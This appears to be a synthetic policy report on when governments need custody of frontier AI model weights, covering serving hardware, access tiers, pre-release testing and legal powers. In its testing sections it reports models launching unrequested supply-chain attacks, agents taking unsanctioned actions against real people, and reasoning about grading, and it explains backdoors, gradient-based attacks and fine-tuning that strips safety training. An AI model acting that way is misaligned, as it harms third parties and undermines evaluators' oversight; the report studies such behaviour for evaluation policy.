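# Which national-security purposes require a government to hold frontier AI model weights

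## What does it mean for a government to hold a model's weights?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, typically a large language model. Its weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model, and they store everything it has learned. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Some publish the weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers.

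Governments want access to frontier models for four purposes. They want to judge a model's dangers before its developer releases it. They want to use the models in military and intelligence work, often on secret material. They want to keep access if the developer goes out of business, withdraws the service, refuses a particular use or has to obey a foreign government's order to stop. And they want public researchers to be able to study the models independently of the companies that built them. Each purpose gives a government some reason to want a copy of the weights, but every copy is one more place from which somebody could steal or misuse them. Governments therefore have reason to consider when a lesser form of access would be enough.

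### What running a model takes

When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own servers instead of going through the developer's cloud, as News.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. The weights are only a file, and the holder still needs computers to run the model.

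Mistral Large 4 is a good example because its French developer, Mistral AI, published the weights on 29 October 2026 and the hardware figures are public. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to the technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), and each parameter can be treated here as one weight. The memory needed to store the weights depends on the precision of each number. At two bytes each they take 2.1 terabytes (TB), and at one byte 1.05 TB. At four bits each they would take about 525 gigabytes (GB), but the actual four-bit file is about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), partly because the format also stores scaling factors.

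A portable drive can store any of these files. To run the model, an operator has to load the weights into the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the multiplications. Spheron, a cloud vendor, gives the memory of two common Nvidia chips as 141 GB for the H200 and 192 GB for the B200. Dividing the size of Large 4's weights by a chip's memory gives the smallest number of those chips that could hold the model.

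| Storage per weight | Size of the weights | H200 chips (141 GB) | B200 chips (192 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2,100 GB | 15 | 11 |
| One byte | 1,050 GB | 8 | 6 |
| Four bits | 610 GB | 5 | 4 |

These figures are minimums, and real installations need more. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page of hardware estimates for Large 4's 675-billion-parameter predecessor, puts that model's weights at about 1,334 GB at two bytes each. Ten H200s could hold them, but ApX specifies sixteen, in two groups of eight, and counts only 90% of each chip's memory as usable. By the same rule, eight H200s offer 1,015 GB, slightly less than Large 4 needs at one byte per weight, so an operator would move up to eight B200s. Mistral's own guidance is in the same range. News.at reports that all the examples in Mistral's model card use eight GPUs, and Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the four-bit version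 needs four B200s or the newer B300s.

The rest of the memory holds the conversations. For Large 3, ApX lists 352 kilobytes per token in context. One conversation that filled Large 3's window of 256,000 tokens would take about 90 GB, well over half the memory of an H200. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. An agency with thousands of users would need many times the minimum.

Large 4 is a "mixture of experts" model. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses only four of them, plus one that always takes part. About 52 billion parameters, a twentieth of the total, are active at a time. This reduces computation, but every expert must still be kept in memory because the next token may go to any of them.

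Enthusiasts have compressed the model much further. Spider's Web describes a version of about 298 GB, and reports that staff at Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory at about 15 tokens a second. Lautier points out that nobody has published a measurement of what is lost at this level of compression. Milder compression also has drawbacks. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a set-up guide for the public serving program vLLM, advises against using the four-bit version of Large 3 for texts beyond about 64,000 tokens and expects a slight loss on images. A government that meant to test the model, or to depend on it, would want the full-size file and hardware that can run it.

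Serving software loads the weights, divides them among the chips, queues users' requests and turns the results back into text. According to the vLLM guide, serving Large 3 takes little more than an installation and one command, which spreads the model over eight H200s. That command relies on a good deal of engineering. NVIDIA describes software that distributes the experts over many chips, balances the load among them and separates reading the prompt from writing the answer. Users of open-weight models can download such programs. A closed developer may well serve its models with its own code, and a government that received the weights without that code, or without a description of the network's architecture, would have a lot of work to do before it could run the model.

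Hosting a model also requires staff. Spider's Web notes that an organisation that hosts its own model must still secure the servers, control who may use them and decide how to store the information that passes through. In a defence ministry, these staff would often need a security clearance as well as skills that are already scarce.

Customers of a closed developer use much more than the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, or trained network, from the system around it, which includes the user interface, data connections and safety filters. The filters are separate programs that check prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and they do not come with the weights. A government with its own copy of the weights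 can run the model without filters, write its own or ask the developer for a set. Mistral uses this as a selling point. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company claims that organisations running the model themselves can apply their own security policies and need not accept their provider's.

Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, because they are part of the file. But developers can produce versions that refuse less. Before the release of Large 4, Mistral planned to give selected security specialists and public authorities a version with looser restrictions and stronger cybersecurity abilities, according to Exame. A government that asks for a model's weights therefore also has to specify which version it wants.

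### From remote access to custody

A government can use a model through an ordinary customer account, hold its own copy of the weights, or use one of several arrangements in between. Much of the argument over custody is about how well the intermediate arrangements can meet a government's needs.

In plain remote access, the model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company that hosts it, and the government sends queries. Mistral, for example, lets customers who do not want to download Large 4 use it on the company's machines, including in a European region where the data stays under EU jurisdiction, according to The Straits Times' *France's Mistral unveils 'Le Chonk', its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this level of access black-box. The outsider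 sees the model's outputs, sometimes including its written-out reasoning, but none of its internals. Black-box access can still go well beyond what the public gets. A developer may let testers in before release, switch off the safety filters for them, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse requests.

Deep remote access lets an outsider work with a model's internals while the weights stay where they are. With grey-box access, the outsider can see or adjust some of the internals, such as the scores for each possible next token or some of the activations (the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text). Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the outsider's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. White-box access, the full form, adds all the activations,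 the gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the result) and fine-tuning towards any goal the outsider specifies.

Researchers disagree on whether white-box access includes seeing the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues include the weights, along with the architecture and training data. Charnock and colleagues do not, and say a developer can provide white-box tools through a programming interface while the weights stay on its servers. Both groups were writing about outside evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, explicitly excluded government regulators, but the terms can be applied to governments too. The wider sense, in which weights, activations and gradients can all be viewed, is more useful here because it shows most clearly that white-box access falls short of custody. An inspector could look up any weight in the model and still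 be unable to run it once the developer closes the connection.

Deep access to a model differs from holding its weights only as long as the interface restricts what data can be taken out. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, possibly to the point of recovering its weights. An inspector with unlimited permission to read the weights could copy them.

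A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that lets one party run its test on another party's model without either seeing the other's material. A contractor-hosted copy runs inside an accredited government network, on machines that a cloud company operates, so the model can process secret data without the data leaving the network. The cloud company then becomes a holder of the weights, meaning an organisation with a usable copy, and the government relies on its contract with that company and on the developer's permission. A third party keeps an escrowed copy sealed and releases it to the government only on agreed conditions, such as the developer's bankruptcy.

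A government has custody of a model's weights when a government body has a usable copy on machines it controls and can run the model without the developer's cooperation. A ministry that downloads Large 4 and runs it on its own eight-GPU machine has custody of that model, and it doesn't need anyone's consent. For a closed model, the developer would have to agree to provide the weights or be compelled by law to do so.

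Custody with the right to retrain also lets the government alter the model and use the result. How useful that right is depends on the government's hardware. Mistral used 3,800 chips to train Large 4, though about eight can run it. Fine-tuning for a narrow task takes far less computing power than training from scratch, but a government without a large computing cluster could not keep a model at the frontier on its own, whatever its contract allowed.

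These arrangements can't be strictly ranked. An escrowed copy gives the government no use of the model today, but perhaps full use after a collapse. A contractor-hosted copy gives it daily use, which may end with the contract.

### What the word custody bundles together

The arrangements differ in where the weights are stored, who has the keys to them, who may run them, who may change them, and who supplies updates. The table shows what is usual in each case, though a contract could change most of the entries.

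| Arrangement | Where the file sits | Who has the keys | Who may run it | Who may change it | Who supplies updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain remote access | Developer's or host's servers | Developer or host | Government, while the developer allows | Developer | Developer |
| Deep remote access | Developer's or host's servers | Developer or host | Government, while the developer allows | Government, within the interface's limits | Developer |
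| Secure enclave | Isolated hardware | Neither side alone | Government, for the agreed test | Nobody during the test | Developer, for each new test |
| Contractor-hosted copy | Government network, contractor's machines | Contractor | Government, while contract and licence last | Whoever the contract names | Developer, through the contractor |
| Escrowed copy | Third party's store | Third party | Nobody before release, then the government | Nobody before release | Developer, if it must deposit new versions |
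| Government custody | Government's machines | Government | Government | Government in practice, perhaps not in law | Developer, if willing |
| Custody with the right to retrain | Government's machines | Government | Government | Government | Developer, if willing, or the government itself |

A government can store a model's weights without having custody of them. A developer could deliver encrypted weights to a government data centre and keep the decryption key, or issue a new key for each session. Serving software that has to check in with the developer before it starts would have much the same effect.

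A government that has the file and the keys may still face legal limits on how it runs the model. News.at reports that the licence for Mistral's Large 4 allows free use, modification and commercial deployment, but that offering the model to others as a service requires a separate agreement with Mistral. A central agency that hosted the model for other departments would have to find out whether that counted as offering a service. The contract for a closed model could be much stricter, and could forbid uses that the government was technically able to pursue.

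A government that holds the weights may also be able to change the model without having permission to do so. Hurel and colleagues distinguish between access that lets an outsider read a model's internals and access that lets them modify those internals. The developer can enforce this distinction over a remote connection, but once a government has a usable copy and enough hardware, only the contract restricts modification. Since fine-tuning can alter what a model refuses to do, developers probably have more reason to withhold the right to modify the model than the right to run it as delivered.

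Custody does less to secure updates than any other component, because a copy stays fixed while frontier models are quickly superseded. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and trained it for another three weeks before publishing the weights. According to Lautier, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can finish tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28 to 41 per cent in that time. A government with a copy of the preview would have been thirteen percentage points behind on that one benchmark within the month. Large 3 came out in December 2025, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) already lists it as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs users to Large 4, although downloaded copies still work. A government that wants later versions of a closed model has to negotiate for them separately, and a developer that has collapsed or fallen out with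 the government will not supply them.

### When a purpose requires custody

A purpose requires custody only if even the best arrangement without custody would leave a real need unmet. Almost any wish for a copy would pass this test if it were applied loosely, so its terms need careful definition.

A government should be able to state a real need without mentioning weights. For example, it may need to put classified documents into the model. Holding the weights is one possible way to meet that need, and using a contractor-hosted copy may be another.

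Holding the weights should be compared with the best lesser arrangement that a developer and a government could actually set up by the time the need arises. That arrangement may be much better than the one on offer today. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and get days where they need weeks. Deeper access for longer periods would solve both problems while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Arrangements that depend on secure enclaves and similar tools may not be ready in time, since Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools will have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

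Much of what custody offers is convenience. An agency with its own copy of the weights does not have to negotiate each new project, wait in a queue or tell a company what it is working on, but it might still be able to do its job without these advantages. Whether custody is required or merely convenient can depend on the purpose. An hour without service is a nuisance to a researcher but might be a serious failure for a military headquarters during an operation. Similarly, one office may simply prefer to keep its work secret from the developer, while another may be legally required to do so.

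The answer can also differ by country. The United States can bind an American developer by contract and by law, while an ally that uses the same model has only the contract. Even a copy hosted on the ally's territory by an American cloud company may stop working if Washington orders the company to withdraw it. The best arrangement an ally can get without holding the weights may therefore be weaker than the one available to the United States.

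Passing the test does not show that custody would work, because an agency cannot use the weights without accelerators and people to run them.

A government can get a copy of an open-weight model whenever it likes. If such a model is good enough for a task, the government can't cite that task as a reason to demand a copy of a closed one. Mistral's Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of capability, according to Lautier. Exame reports that Mistral describes it as close to the frontier in programming, cybersecurity and financial analysis, and as ahead of even closed frontier models at locating objects in images. It may be good enough for translating intercepted messages. But a government that wants to judge the dangers of a particular unreleased model can't use Large 4 instead, because it needs to examine the unreleased model itself.

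## Can a government test a model before release without holding it?

A government can do most pre-release testing without holding the model's weights. Government testers in the United States and Britain already examine models before release, and their disclosures suggest they do so through remote access to specially prepared versions. Critics argue that these tests miss too much, and some of their arguments could be read as reasons to hand over the weights. Knowing what testers do and need at each step helps in judging those arguments.

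### What each step of a test requires

In a pre-release evaluation, testers try to find out what harm a model could do, or help someone do, after its release. Cyberattacks are the best-documented example.

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and how. For example, a criminal group might use the model to break into a company's network, or a coding agent might slip malicious code into a software package that many other programs depend on (a supply-chain attack). Testers can write this description without access to the model, though information from the developer helps. Charnock and colleagues list several kinds of useful information, including the topics the developer left out of the training data, the share of the data with dangerous uses, and the tools the released product will have. A government would have to ask for all of this even if it had the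 weights, because it can't read the training data from them.

Testers next try to find the most that the model can do, which is called capability elicitation. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless, so testers build software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow cyber tasks and several simulated networks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average, and completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts.

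A test like this needs only black-box access, in which testers send text to the model, receive text back and run the tools on their own machines. They do need plenty of queries and time. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent (95 per cent interval), and more attempts would narrow that range. Testers should also see the model's written-out reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where that reasoning considers how the model will be graded, which a tester who saw only the final answers could easily miss.

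Grey-box access improves the estimates. Testers who can see the model's scores for each possible next token can calculate how likely an answer is instead of sampling the model repeatedly. Fine-tuning on the task can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

For the third step, the testers need a variant of the model with reduced safeguards. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and an attacker may later find a way around it. A helpful-only version with the filters off meets this need, and the testers can query it remotely. If the developer won't make such a version, testers with fine-tuning access can often make one themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testers could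 do this fine-tuning on the developer's servers, as long as the developer doesn't screen the training examples.

The testers then attack the safeguards, which requires at least black-box access to the planned product, including its filters. A copy of the weights would not serve this purpose because the filters are separate programs. Testers do better if they can also see how the filters score each prompt. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their filters, along with the scores, details of the design and a list of known weaknesses.

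Testers can write their report without further access to the model, but they must be able to rerun a disputed result on the version they tested. They also benefit from knowing what the developer found. In one limited but useful disclosure, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

| Step | Least access that suffices | What deeper access adds |
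|---|---|---|
| Threat model | None, only information from the developer | Details of training data and planned tools |
| Capability elicitation | Black-box, with written-out reasoning and ample queries | Steadier estimates from token scores, higher ceilings from fine-tuning |
| Variant with reduced safeguards | Black-box access to a version the developer prepares | Fine-tuning, so that testers can prepare their own |
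| Attack on the safeguards | Black-box access to the planned product | Filter scores, and gradients to guide the search for attacks |
| Report | None, if the tested version stays available | Internal results for comparison |

### What American and British testers get

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American government's main point of contact with the industry for testing. It has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. Anthropic and OpenAI had been partners since August 2024 and later renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

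By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't mention any transfer of weights or say where a model runs during a classified test. The developer might open a secure connection to its own servers or place a copy inside a government network.

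A second American route comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

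Thirty days is just long enough to be a reasonable test period. It contains 20 to 22 working days, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. A developer could still comply with the order by offering the American government only two weeks.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August. The threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the models would be stored in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether those environments belong to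 the developers or to the government. If an agency runs the environments without the developer's help, the American preview already gives the government custody of the models for up to a month.

The framework exempts open-weight models, although officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering whether to include them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Testing before release matters more for open models, because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model if a danger comes to light later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Once the weights are released, a government can download them and run any test it likes, but so can everyone else. The framework relies on cooperation, so it was unlikely to reach China's open models anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*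 (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

British practice is easier to see in detail because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its results. On 28 September 2026 it described a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The test was a simulation that included invented maintainers of open-source software. Nobody had asked the model to attack them, but it completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

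Another simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, reports that over 54,218 tasks, Astra's behaviour drew 34 serious warnings and Sol's drew 73. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better across a large set of tasks and worse in one particular situation. A government that relied only on the second test would have missed what AISI found, and a copy of the weights would not have helped unless somebody had also thought of the scenario. Both tests relied on the models' behaviour, which testers can observe through a remote connection.

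In an earlier test on 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran in configurations that customers cannot buy. AISI had deliberately disabled the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" for that reason.

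The fault in this incident lay in AISI's test environment. The developers held the weights, and moving them to a government building would not have prevented it. A government that tests dangerous models needs a well-isolated laboratory whatever kind of access it has. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security of its evaluations.

As far as public accounts show, both institutes work mainly with black-box access to model versions not offered to ordinary customers, plus some grey-box information about the filters. Neither has described taking custody of a closed model.

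### Does the case against black-box testing call for a copy?

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, when outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as was publicly known, used little more than queries and summary documents. Their main objection to such audits is that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model has a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, a tester who sends prompts and reads the answers will almost certainly never find that phrase.

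Testers with access to a model's internals can search for attacks more systematically. A program can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would push the model closest to a forbidden answer, then revise the prompt step by step instead of guessing. The attacks it finds often look like gibberish that no human tester would have typed. Testers can also alter the model's activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack, to see whether a harmful behaviour appears that no ordinary prompt had triggered.

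Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that may flatter its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A tester limited to queries can collect examples and look for a pattern, but one with access to the activations can check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell them apart, the model has little to base the flattery on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, but black-box testing has no equivalent. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

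*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), another paper on AI audits, reaches a different conclusion. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It argues that black-box tests show how the system would behave in use and carry less risk than deeper access. That argument is reasonable for attacks on the finished product, but weaker for hidden abilities, which by definition don't show up in ordinary behaviour.

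Even if Casper and colleagues are entirely right, their argument does not show that a government needs custody of a model to test it. They describe "de facto white-box" access, the fullest form of deep remote access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A table in their paper lists ten techniques for examining the model itself and shows which kinds of access permit each one. Black-box access allows four of them. De facto and full white-box access both allow all ten, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning. Full white-box access differs only in that the auditor can also copy the parameters, which is not a testing technique.

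The same table lists four techniques that even full white-box access to the model does not permit, because they need documents, data or source code from the developer. An evaluator working at the developer's office with access to these materials, but without a copy of the weights, would be better placed to use those techniques than a government that held only the weights.

In practice, deep remote access hardly exists yet. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access, including fine-tuning and token scores, clearly within reach of frontier companies. But when they published in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that evaluators find more with white-box access comes from open-weight models.

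Casper and colleagues point out that an interface for auditors is hard to engineer because it has to be flexible enough for unforeseen tests while preventing an auditor from reconstructing the model. Some requests that look harmless are dangerous. For example, an auditor might be able to work out the weights from certain products of weights and activations. One proposal is for auditors to develop their tests on a mock model and for the developer to then run those tests on the real one.

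A government that can't wait for better interfaces could send its testers to the developer. The developer's own researchers presumably already compute gradients and inspect activations on the company's machines. An embedded evaluator could use the same tools and hardware, and would need an account, a desk and a security agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities in person. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some members of an audit team see the most sensitive information on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

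An evaluator embedded at the developer could probably start sooner than a government could set up its own copy. An agency that received the weights would first need accelerators, serving code and staff to run the model, and it would need considerably more memory to compute gradients than to answer queries. The arguments against black-box testing are a good reason to demand deeper access, but I can't find anything in them that requires the government to hold the weights.

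### What a copy could still add

Holding a copy of the model it tested would not prove to a government that the developer releases the same model, although some argue for a copy on these grounds. Their concern is reasonable, as Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 working days before release, so the deployed version may differ too much from the one evaluators tested. But a copy doesn't show what the developer's servers are running a month later, and a developer intent on deception could have given the government a different file in the first place.

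Proving that the released model is the one the government tested requires checking the release itself. The developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. On release day, an inspector could check that the file loaded on the company's servers has the same fingerprint. The inspector would need access to the servers, but nobody outside the company would need a copy of the weights. A government that held a copy could run a cruder check by sending the same prompts to its copy and to the public service and comparing the answers, though filters, hidden instructions and random sampling would make the comparison less reliable. The developer could also keep the tested version running for this comparison, but the government would then have to trust that nobody had altered it.

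Certainty would be hard to achieve. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the model and its surrounding software change. The same is true of tests on a government copy.

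A second argument for holding a copy of the model is that when a government tests it on the developer's servers, the developer can record every prompt. This is a problem when the tests are secret, but logging can also spoil a test that contains no secrets. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A government with its own copy could run the tests without showing the developer its questions.

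The developer could instead agree, or be ordered, to turn off its logs. To verify this, the government would need access to the machines hosting the model. But logs also protect the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected and what they did, and the American framework reportedly requires detailed logs. A sensible compromise might be to record who connected, when, and how much data left the server, but not the content of the prompts. An enclave would give stronger protection if it could handle a frontier model.

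The third argument is that remote access depends on the developer's goodwill. A company that dislikes a result can shorten or refuse the next test, or end access before anyone has repeated the last one. With a copy, the government could rerun its tests on that version indefinitely. But it would need a new copy of each new model, and without a legal power it would have to ask for each one. A law that compels access can remove the dependence on goodwill without requiring the developer to hand over the weights.

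### What the law lets a government demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers that refuse face fines. The Commission can use this power when the information it has requested from a developer is insufficient, or when its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

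Article 92 doesn't list weights, but its detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) and in force since 10 August, provide that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. Access may extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Since the Commission can ask for access to the hosting infrastructure, it has a way to check that the developer complied.

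This comes close to a legal description of the embedded evaluator. It is less clear whether it also covers custody. The regulation mentions access to the weights but never delivery of a copy, and it requires the access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A developer could argue that an inspection on its premises is enough. The Commission could reply that developers may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but it would have to explain what evaluators could do with a copy that they could not do with employee-level access.

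The Commission's power is also poorly suited to testing models before release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it excludes most unreleased models. The Commission can act urgently to keep a model off the market, but only if it finds a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Commission holds this power as a regulator, and it gives a member state's defence ministry or intelligence service no access of its own.

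The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, goes further on weights. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to provide, on request, the materials necessary for the programme, which may include code, training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". The department could therefore demand a copy of the weights, and could do so early, because the duty applies even to a developer that has only taken steps to start a training run.

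The word "necessary" gives developers some room to object, since nearly every test can be done without a copy. But until it complied, a developer that objected could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill also sets no rules for how the department should protect the weights or when it should delete them. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed the bill as a proposal in its latest record, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), whose copy of the text dates from February 2026.

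| Route | Status | May the developer refuse? | Access to weights | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | In use | Yes | None disclosed | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Yes | Not specified | Yes, for up to 30 days |
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | In force | No, on pain of fines | Yes, delivery of a copy unclear | Doubtful |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | No, on pain of fines and a release ban | Yes, delivery on request | Yes |

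No existing arrangement gives a government both the right to test a model before release and the right to examine its internals. The United States can get access before release, but developers can refuse it. The EU can get access to a model's internals, though this may come too late. A law could provide both by requiring developers to give evaluators employee-level access for a fixed period before release, and the developer could keep the weights.

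An ally without such a law has to accept whatever access a foreign developer offers. Even Britain's institute, which is among the most experienced in the world, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

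## What if the tests themselves are secret?

Remote testing works only if testers are allowed to send their questions to the developer's servers, and they are not allowed to for some of the gravest dangers. A precise question about how a nuclear weapon works can reveal what its author knows, and American law treats information about the design of such weapons as a special category of secret called Restricted Data. Questions that could reveal an intelligence service's hacking methods or an unrepaired flaw in a military network raise the same problem.

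Sometimes only the answer key is secret. Anyone can ask a chatbot how a bomb works, but it takes a weapons designer to tell which parts of the reply are right. Testers could send unclassified questions to the model remotely and grade the answers on a classified machine. This works for a fixed list of questions, but much less well when experts ask follow-up questions based on the model's answers, because anyone reading the logs could see which answers they pursued or dropped and guess which were correct.

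If the test questions are secret too, the developer can deliver a copy of the model to a network the government has accredited for classified information, or both sides can send their material into a secure enclave. The government can also rewrite part of what it knows in a form it may share. American nuclear officials have tried both an accredited network and rewriting.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

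The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In a pilot due to run until February 2025, its experts tried to get first Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The company did not disclose the pilot's findings.

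It did not say exactly where the model ran either. Anthropic later mentioned only a "secure environment". Axios reports that the company used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Amazon's secure computing for the intelligence agencies to a 2013 deal. Amazon therefore probably operated the machines and held the copy, but no public source confirms this.

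FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, again with Amazon. The earlier tests must therefore have run somewhere else, under a narrower permission, or without the agency's most sensitive material. There is no public information about what happened to the copy afterwards.

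After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that they turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations, which the company announced on 21 August 2025.

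Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had users' conversations to protect. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked their labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

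Those figures are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be 3 or 4 per cent, which matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. In use, the classifier did flag some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and a later step that reviewed several conversations together cleared them. Shareable substitutes can test a filter reasonably well, but the NNSA needed the model in a setting where it could use secret information to find out whether the model knows something that only weapons designers know.

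### Classified tests across the agencies

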